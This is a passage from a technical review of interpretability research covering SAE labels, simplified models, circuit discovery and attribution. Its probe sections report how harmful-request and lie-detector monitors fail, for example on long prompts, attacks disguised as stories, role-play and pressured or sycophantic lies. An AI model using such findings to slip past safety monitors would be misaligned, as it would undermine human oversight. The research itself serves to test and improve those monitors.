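People label SAE features in much the same way, although a language model now often writes the label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) checked some of these labels on Google's Gemma-2-9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" to detect whether a text mentioned living rooms. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that ranks everything backwards scores 0.

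The feature described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the text was translated into French. It was more active on the English phrase than on translations into any of 15 other languages, and was inactive on the French one. The description therefore fit the English data well but was too broad for the feature. Another label was wrong even on familiar text. A feature described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" detected Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989.

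Many researchers had hoped that probes built on a few SAE features would transfer better than ordinary probes because they would pick up fewer accidental cues. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with altered text, such as cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. The researchers then had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped the ones that looked accidental. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than it had fallen when the text changed. Accidental features therefore explained only a small part of the drop. Even relevant features, such as one for living rooms, did not work on the new text.

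### Simplified copies of a model

Researchers often try to understand an attention head by compressing its activations to a few dimensions that they can plot. The compressed version is in effect a simpler model, and Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2024) tested how well it predicts the original model's behavior. They trained two-layer transformers on Dyck strings, the nested brackets that Wen and colleagues also studied. The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting.

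A head sets its attention weights by comparing a vector at the current position (the query) with a vector at each earlier position (the key). Friedman and colleagues simplified a model by keeping only the main directions along which these vectors varied on a sample of training strings. They then compared the simplified model's predictions with those of the original.

With only four dimensions, the copy agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions when the order of opening and closing brackets was familiar from training. On new orders, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the copy often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the copy would have underestimated how well the original generalises. The remaining dimensions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which were enough for familiar strings but not for new ones.

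A different simplification had the opposite effect. The second layer's head puts nearly all its attention on one bracket, so the researchers modified the model to put all of it there. The modified model matched the original on every test except strings with deeper nesting than any in training. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the modified model did slightly better. The explanation that the head attends to the last unmatched bracket leaves out the small amount of attention that goes elsewhere, and that attention caused errors on these strings.

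Friedman and colleagues repeated the compression test on the more practical task of predicting the next character of computer code. They trained four-layer models on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, possibly because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. The gap between languages was especially large when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

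Probes on larger models show a similar loss. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect whether a model's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA were correct. When the activations of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 were compressed from 2,304 dimensions to 64, the probe kept 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, another question set. It kept only 56% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. With 16 dimensions, it kept 72% on TriviaQA but was no longer distinguishable from guessing on PopQA.

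### Probes for harmful requests

A probe takes very little compute to run because it uses activations the model has already computed. This makes probes attractive for detecting dangerous requests, but users will write requests that the training data did not include. In published results, transfer to new text ranges from almost perfect to almost none.

In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They then tested it on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) that were not in its training data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained similar probes on seven models and tested them on malicious prompts from datasets not used in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes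 on short requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on very long prompts that contained such a request among large amounts of ordinary code.

| Probe | Measure | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, linear probe | AUROC | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Wang, Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 99.5% | 29.0% and 41.7% on two malicious sets |
| Wang, Wei and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B | Accuracy | 99.4% | 0.0% and 1.2% on the same sets |
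| Kramár and colleagues, linear probe | Attacks caught | 86% | 1% |
| Kramár and colleagues, redesigned probe | Attacks caught | 91% | 97% |

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, while accuracy also depends on where the researchers put the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless". A probe could rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one and still score 0% on a new malicious set, if it scored every prompt in that set below the old cutoff. This difference between the measures may explain some of the contrast between the Google DeepMind probe and the worst results.

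The training data mattered too. Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts to be harmless but keep their form, for example by turning a request for bomb-making instructions into one about bread. The probes still labelled most of these as malicious, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions to remove the typical form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. On familiar data, a classifier that only counted words and phrases, with no access to the model's activations, scored between 84% and 100%. High accuracy on such data is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found a representation of harm.

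Smith and colleagues had removed some cues of this kind before training. While inspecting SAE features, they noticed that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. They also included harmless prompts with harmful wording, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They think their linear probe would have transferred less well without the clean-up.

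The same report compared SAE probes with the linear probe. A single SAE feature could not separate the training examples. About 20 features could, but they transferred less well than the linear probe. Training a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, rather than the activations themselves, lowered performance by 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on new data. As with the simplified bracket models, the information left out mattered little until the text changed. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

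In the Gemini tests, the linear probe failed because it averaged its score over every token, so a short request in a prompt of up to a million tokens barely changed the result. The redesigned probe uses the highest average in any window of ten tokens. It was trained only on short prompts but still caught nearly all the long attacks, though it flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5%. It missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

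### Probes for truth and lies

Researchers have also trained probes to detect whether a statement is true, then tested them on statements negated with the word "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they systematically mistook true statements for false ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both forms. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes carried over to negated statements better in more capable models. They did so on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

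Probes transfer less reliably between kinds of task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for correct answers generally fail on new tasks, except where two tasks rely on similar features, and concludes that models have no universal truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) disputes that inference, arguing that a probe may fail on new data even when a general direction exists, because its training examples did not single that direction out.

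In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. This supports the existence of a general truth direction, but the probe's training data included every kind of falsehood in the test, so it might still miss other kinds.

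Ying and colleagues predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer to new data by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on that data (R² = 0.98). They weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary along each direction, since the ordinary similarity measure predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56). The method needs labelled examples from the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining why a probe failed than for predicting failure in advance.

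Deception probes also perform unevenly across datasets. A widely used method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues pairs factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, then trains a probe to identify which instruction the model received. The original probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Gemma 2 9B. The resulting probe scored 0.984 on a dataset where the model is instructed to lie, but 0.374 on one where it is pressured to contradict facts it has learned. Probes trained separately on each of ten datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them, so the activations usually contained enough information to detect deception. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for the specific kind of deception an organisation is worried about.

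von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues that mislead such probes. They asked models factual questions twice, once as a normal assistant and once in the role of, say, a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight published probes they tested could separate the true answers from the false ones. But the role alone gave the right label away, since every false answer came with a role-play prompt. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same role-play prompt and ran the probes again.

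A further test paired correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. For example, the model was told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]". The results below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Wrong answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
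| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two probes that stayed stable under a shared prompt still ranked wrong answers that obeyed the prompt as more truthful than right answers that disobeyed it. Von Klinski and colleagues expanded the training data of true and false statements with questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer. A probe trained on the expanded data scored perfectly on the obedience test, which is unsurprising because they designed the data to remove that cue. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is stronger evidence, since the training data contained no role-play characters. Other cues probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect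 on all three of their tests for suspected cues but scored 0.171 on role-play with a shared prompt.

These scores also depend on how the researchers define a lie. They count any answer that contradicts what the model would say as a normal assistant, even when a user has asked for role-play. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails by that definition, although someone checking whether the character was sincere might consider it correct.

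Bhandari and colleagues also improved transfer by removing cues. They added "True" or "False" after each trivia answer and trained the probe to judge whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each appeared equally often with both words, so an answer's length or style could not reveal the label. On Gemma 2, this probe scored 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on PopQA, while a conventional one scored 0.77 and 0.54. Across three models, probes trained with the new labels did better than conventional ones in five of six tests on unfamiliar questions. But the two kinds of probe read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

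In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe trained only on English detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000. The living-room feature failed on French, so a single result does not establish whether explanations generally hold when the language changes. *Rift* also tested whether probes transfer between model families, and the results were mixed once the honest and deceptive prompts were equally long.

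### Directions that detect and directions that steer

A direction that works as a probe across different text may not work for steering. Ying and colleagues added their truth directions to the model's activations and measured its confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Directions specific to one domain increased this relative confidence. The general direction, which distinguished true from false statements across all the domains, slightly reduced performance. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce its answers.

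Steering can also work unevenly across behaviours, as the honesty direction did in the fine-tuned Llama model. Testing whether steering works on new kinds of prompt therefore requires measuring the model's answers to them, because a good probe score on those prompts does not show that adding the direction will help.

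## Circuits retested on reworded versions of the same task

Wang and colleagues assembled the IOI circuit by hand, through a long series of patching experiments. Researchers now mostly use software that extracts a circuit from any dataset of prompts, so they can reword the prompts, repeat the search and compare the circuits. The new circuit often differs from the old one. This could mean the model handles the reworded prompts differently, or only that the software found another of several circuits that work equally well.

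### How automated circuit discovery works

The software treats the model as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers. A connection runs between two components wherever the later one can read what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and a model with eight billion parameters has about a million. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the cue for the right answer. In the apple sentence, the second "John" might become "Paul".
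2. For each pair, score every connection by how much the logit difference would change if that connection carried its activation from the corrupted prompt.
3. Average each connection's scores over the whole dataset.
4. Keep the top-ranked connections, either a fixed share, such as 5%, or the fewest that reach a target faithfulness.

Measuring the scores directly takes a separate run of the model for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them all at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the logit difference is to that activation. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the original. Another method, ACDC, starts from the whole model and goes through the connections one at a time, removing each one if the output barely changes without it.

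Rai, Geva and Yao point out that averaging scores across prompts assumes a single mechanism per task. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset rely on one connection and half on another. If each connection scores 0.8 on its own half and 0 on the other, both average 0.4 and outrank a connection that scores 0.3 on every prompt. The circuit then contains two connections that the model never uses together. Averaging can also exclude from the circuit a connection that affects every answer, because scores of 0.8 on half the prompts and −0.8 on the rest average to zero.

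### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues combined unrelated tasks, including simple addition and entity binding, to see whether faithfulness would reveal such a mixture. In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. If box D holds the medicine and box C a rose, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". They extracted circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 600 addition prompts, 600 entity-binding prompts, or 300 of each, and kept 5% of the connections each time.

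| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for it. The mixed circuit is largely a combination of the two specialised circuits. Of its connections, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who had only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily describe it as one mechanism.

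The same thing happened with EAP-IG in all ten combinations of model and task pair that the researchers tried, and in GPT-2 small when they measured the effect of each connection directly. With the cruder EAP, it happened in seven of nine combinations. One exception was the pair in the table, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that discovery can merge two mechanisms without any sign of it in the faithfulness score.

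### Variants of a single task

A dataset for one task might unintentionally contain a mixture similar to the deliberate one of addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of items, the sentence structure or the kind of label. One IOI variant replaces the names with letters, so that a sentence about Person X and Person Y ends "Person X gave a drink to Person" and the answer is "Y". In the fourth task, sequence completion, the model has to continue a repeated list of names.

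They then ran transfer tests, which evaluate a circuit on inputs other than those used to find it. On each variant's test prompts, they compared the variant's own circuit with one from another variant. They counted a failure if the other variant's circuit scored lower by more than the noise. The noise, which they estimated by redrawing the test prompts many times, was typically about 0.06.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
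|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for sequence completion transferred every time, so rewording a task does not always change the circuit.

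The largest drops came from entity-binding prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and ask about one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.80 on those questions and at least 0.68 on questions about each of the second to seventh boxes, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. (Rai and colleagues give the first score as 0.93 in their main text, but their full results list 0.80.) The circuit for the eighth box scored 0.93 on its own questions. Most of the first-box circuit's loss therefore came at the final position, which suggests that the model has a separate way of retrieving the last item in a list.

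Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs whose circuits transfer in neither direction as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms, and some of these pairs are convincing. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The name and letter circuits also failed to transfer in either direction in the other two models.

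Other pairs are weaker, because the test treats a higher score as better even above 1. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.96 on questions about the third box, and the third-box circuit scored 1.08. The test counts the eighth-box circuit's score as a failure, although it is closer to the full model's behaviour. The test can also count a mismatch as a success, as it did when the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, well above the full model.

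### Which kinds of variation matter

A circuit can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, study three kinds of variation:

- Resampling variance: the circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution.
- Rephrasing variance: the circuit changes when they reword the prompts.
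- Sample-wise variance: the faithfulness of a circuit differs sharply from one prompt to the next.

They reduce **resampling variance** with a new scoring method, CEAP. EAP-IG and CEAP both move from the corrupted input to the original in small steps. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. CEAP instead multiplies the change during each step by the gradient at that step, then adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there. If the gradient is 2 at the first step and 0 at the second, the output rises by 2. EAP-IG gives the activation a score of 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1, but CEAP gives it 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, which matches the rise in the output.

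Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that when the contributions of several components simply add up, CEAP ranks the components by how much patching each one would change the output. EAP-IG can get this order wrong. They also ran each method on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, in four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

They consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness score from 1. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, it was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 when they added more. This happens mostly because the score is divided by how much the model's preference for the right verb changes between the corrupted and original prompts, which can be very little. A circuit that is off by 0.1 has an unfaithfulness of 0.2 if the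 preference changes by 0.5, but 10 if it changes by only 0.01. Rai and colleagues dropped one pair of variants for a similar reason. On boxes named by colour, Qwen scored almost the same as the empty circuit, so the estimated noise was larger than 1.

Rewording a task can change the circuit that researchers find. Wu, Tonin and Cevher extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates formed two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks, indirect object identification (IOI) and number comparison. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, the researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

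This matters for anyone who wants to control a model through its circuits. In one case, the researchers took a circuit from one prompt and patched it to make plural verbs more likely on another prompt, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They also tested models trained to have mostly zero parameters, which tend to have smaller circuits. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did the circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap could come from components that serve several purposes rather than from one shared algorithm. Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit, which reverses the usual definition.

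Their comparisons of templates show which connections each circuit contains, but not whether the circuit for one template would work on another. These comparisons alone don't show whether the model uses a different algorithm for each template.

### Two families of IOI prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked more closely at what the components exchange. Their method, ACC++, traces one prompt at a time, starting from the components that directly affect the score of the right answer. For each attention head, it looks for the earlier components that made the head attend where it did, removing their contributions one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for those earlier components. The result lists the components involved and the signals between them. A signal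 is the part of a component's output that lies along a direction the head reads.

The researchers traced IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of names, then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by whether the indirect object or the subject comes first, and wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more groups, which were small and followed the wording.

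In GPT-2 small, the same name mover head in layer 9 is used for both name orders, but it receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover head picks out the name with that mark. This would not work if Kelly came first, and the head then relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, but the signals differ however they are described.

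Rai and colleagues' results on GPT-2 small partly support this division. Each row below gives one circuit's performance on each order of names.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness, indirect object first | Faithfulness, subject first |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object first | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Subject first | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Both orders mixed | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The subject-first circuit works almost as well on the other order as that order's own circuit does, but the reverse is not true. If the two orders used entirely separate mechanisms, both transfers should have failed. The mixed circuit works much better on one order than on the other, and a single score for the whole dataset would hide this difference.

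Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI circuits grouped first by sentence template and then by prompt language (English, Spanish, French or Portuguese). The circuits for different languages shared many components but used partly different signals, so a list of shared components can make two computations look more alike than they are.

### Different circuits that do the same work

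The opposite mistake is also possible, because circuits that look specialised can be interchangeable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, after which it should repeat the target. The rule is the same whichever words appear, so the researchers could change how common the words were without changing the task.

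Researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data and added a control set that drew on all four. They ran ACDC three times on each set for each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with new prompts each time. This gave 75 circuits.

Most of the variation between circuits came from rerunning the search, not from word frequency. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than those from different bands in every model, but the differences were small. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words.

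Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections common to all five sets of prompts, added those found for only one set, and measured accuracy on every set. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common ones. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on the prompts they came from and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. In the other models, this proportion was between 81% and 96%.

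Most of the circuits' performance came from a shared core of connections. Those found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Keeping only the connections found for all five sets was too strict, and recovered only 14% of the performance in the largest model. ACDC seems to keep some interchangeable routes and drop others, so a single search can miss a useful connection.

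The researchers also tested the models without using the circuits. They replaced the activation at the final position with one from another prompt and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. Models with 160 million parameters or more did so at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band. The models settled on their answers in later layers when the words were rare, but they still appeared to use the same mechanism.

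A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results, although circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently bigger. Both studies used only Pythia models and varied only word frequency. The method also ignores where in the sentence the model uses a connection, so it could miss differences in position.

Circuits can differ far more than these and still perform the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subgraphs that overlap by only 4.1% but both perform IOI with perfect accuracy. It uses the name "Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis" for the belief that each function has a single privileged mechanism. Méloux and colleagues had counted many valid circuits in tiny XOR networks, and the IOI results suggest that language models have the same kind of redundancy.

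#### Coarse evaluation and a control experiment

Bayat Makou and colleagues think a common way of scoring circuits has hidden this redundancy. Many studies choose individual connections but then test the circuit with every outgoing connection from the chosen components switched on, including many that the search rejected. For the core common to all five sets of prompts, this test gave accuracies of 0.51 to 0.99, while the chosen connections alone gave 0.12 to 0.62. The test inflated accuracy by amounts ranging from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest, so an incomplete circuit can score almost perfectly.

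The choice of unit also affects how consistent circuits appear. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared each prompt's circuit with the units that recur in at least half the prompts for a task. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit belonged to this shared set. But switching off a different task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as switching off the right one, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. When the units were single neurons, circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but only 3.9% of a prompt's circuit was shared. High consistency across prompts can therefore come from units that the model needs for almost everything.

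A finding of no specialisation is informative only if the method could have detected specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, switching off the attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and switching off the MLPs there damaged only the memorised answers, which showed that the two rules relied on different components.

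The same procedure found the difference in all six. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. Two mechanisms that compete or share parts in a large model might be harder to tell apart.

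### How to read a transfer table

The two main findings are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues also changed the length of lists, the position of the answer and the kind of label. Copying rare words is less likely to require a different method than handling the last item in a list. Together, the studies show that finding different circuits, or a single faithful one, does not prove how many mechanisms a model uses.

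A transfer test can help distinguish these possibilities. The faithfulness scores and overlaps below are invented. A and B are two wordings of the same task, and the mixed circuit comes from equal numbers of prompts in each wording.

| Likely explanation | A's circuit on A | B's circuit on A | B's circuit on B | A's circuit on B | Mixed circuit on A, B | Overlap of A's and B's circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
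| One mechanism | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Two mechanisms | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.45 |
| B's mechanism includes A's, or A's circuit is incomplete | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Circuits too poor to tell | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33, 0.31 | 0.40 |

The useful comparison is between two circuits on the same test prompts. In the row for two mechanisms, A's own circuit scores 0.90 on A, while B's circuit scores 0.20. The mixed circuit does well in each of the first three rows, so its score cannot distinguish them. Overlap doesn't help either, and here it is lower for one mechanism than for two. Overlap in real results can show the same pattern. Interchangeable copying circuits in the largest Pythia model had an average overlap of 0.37, while in the study by Rai and colleagues, the pairs that failed to transfer in either direction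 had a median of 0.45. Even two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58.

One-way transfer was the most common result in that study and is the hardest to interpret. It can arise without a second mechanism, as the copying circuits show. The circuits for common words did worse on rare words, which Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute to those circuits' smaller size. Rai and colleagues ruled out a difference in size by giving every circuit the same share of connections, but a fixed-size circuit may still leave out connections that matter more for one variant. They also warn that if the model is much less accurate on one set of prompts, a drop may reflect only the difficulty of those prompts. Repeating the search several times and testing only the chosen connections would make an accidental difference easier to recognise.

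Successful transfer can also be misleading. A large enough circuit passes any transfer test, because the full model scores 1 on everything, and a circuit may transfer when the algorithm attributed to it does not. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes IOI prompts that name Mary three times and John only twice, so that suppressing the most repeated name would give the wrong answer. Rai and colleagues used a milder version, in which both names appear twice, as in the passages that Wang and colleagues wrote to test their algorithm. The algorithm does not explain the answers on these milder prompts, yet GPT-2 small's ordinary IOI circuit scored 0.61 on them, slightly above the 0.56 of the circuit found on the prompts themselves.

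### Grouping prompts before the search

A transfer table requires researchers to guess in advance which differences between prompts might matter. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by the model's own activity instead. They score the connections on each prompt as usual, but before averaging the scores, they record the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of each prompt's total score. A standard clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar sets, and the usual search finds one circuit for each group.

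The method worked well when the dataset contained different tasks. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits from the sequence groups scored close to zero on almost all IOI prompts, and vice versa. When the researchers divided the same prompts at random, the resulting circuits worked on both tasks.

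Within a single task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, between 87% and 100% of prompts were placed in a group dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% by chance. But only four of the seven produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants, and a random division showed some separation in two. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random division. The researchers also set the number of groups within each task themselves, because the algorithm's estimates were too high. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset would not know the right number.

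The groups also depend on which connections score highly, and the copying study shows that differences in these scores can be harmless. Rai and colleagues therefore treat each group as a hypothesis, to be tested by running its circuit on prompts from the other groups. They have no settled way to assign a new prompt to a group, so it is not yet clear which circuit applies to it.

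## Different methods and settings applied to the same behaviour

Suppose a system outputs 1 if input A or input B is on, and 0 otherwise. When both are on, the output is 1. Deleting only A doesn't change the output, because B is still on, and deleting only B doesn't change it either. A method that measures each input's contribution by deleting it therefore gives both inputs a score of 0.

Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores that SHAP estimates, give a different result. The calculation starts with both inputs off, switches them on one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. Whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each input ½.

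Both methods are correct, but deletion measures what the system would lose without an input, while Shapley values divide credit for the output among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that a deletion score is a single term of the Shapley average, the one for adding the input to all the others. Restoration does the opposite of deletion, starting with every input off and switching one on. The table applies all three methods to four rules, with A and B both on.

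| Rule | Deletion (A, B) | Restoration (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| A and B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| A plus B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

No single column distinguishes all four rules, but any two together do. Shapley values are the same for "or" and "and", deletion scores are the same for "and" and "plus", and restoration scores are the same for "or" and "plus".

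Whole models can be redundant in the same way as A and B. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) treats 18 models attempting 880 programming problems as a team that solves a problem if any member does. When three models solve a problem, each gets a Shapley value of one third, although the team would still solve it if any one of them were removed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same issue for teams of language-model agents, where measuring an agent's contribution by deleting it gives the agent no credit if a duplicate can do its work.

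### Components that compensate for each other

When some parts of a model are removed, others can also compensate, as Wang and colleagues found when they removed the name mover heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that deleting three name movers from the same circuit changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Deleting the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

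Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one under any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model. They therefore delete the name mover heads and measure how much the importance of each remaining head increases. Ranking heads by this increase identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Deleting other sets of three heads gave only 0.40, even though the damage was similar, so the ranking depends on which heads are deleted. The method works only if the researcher already knows which heads to delete.

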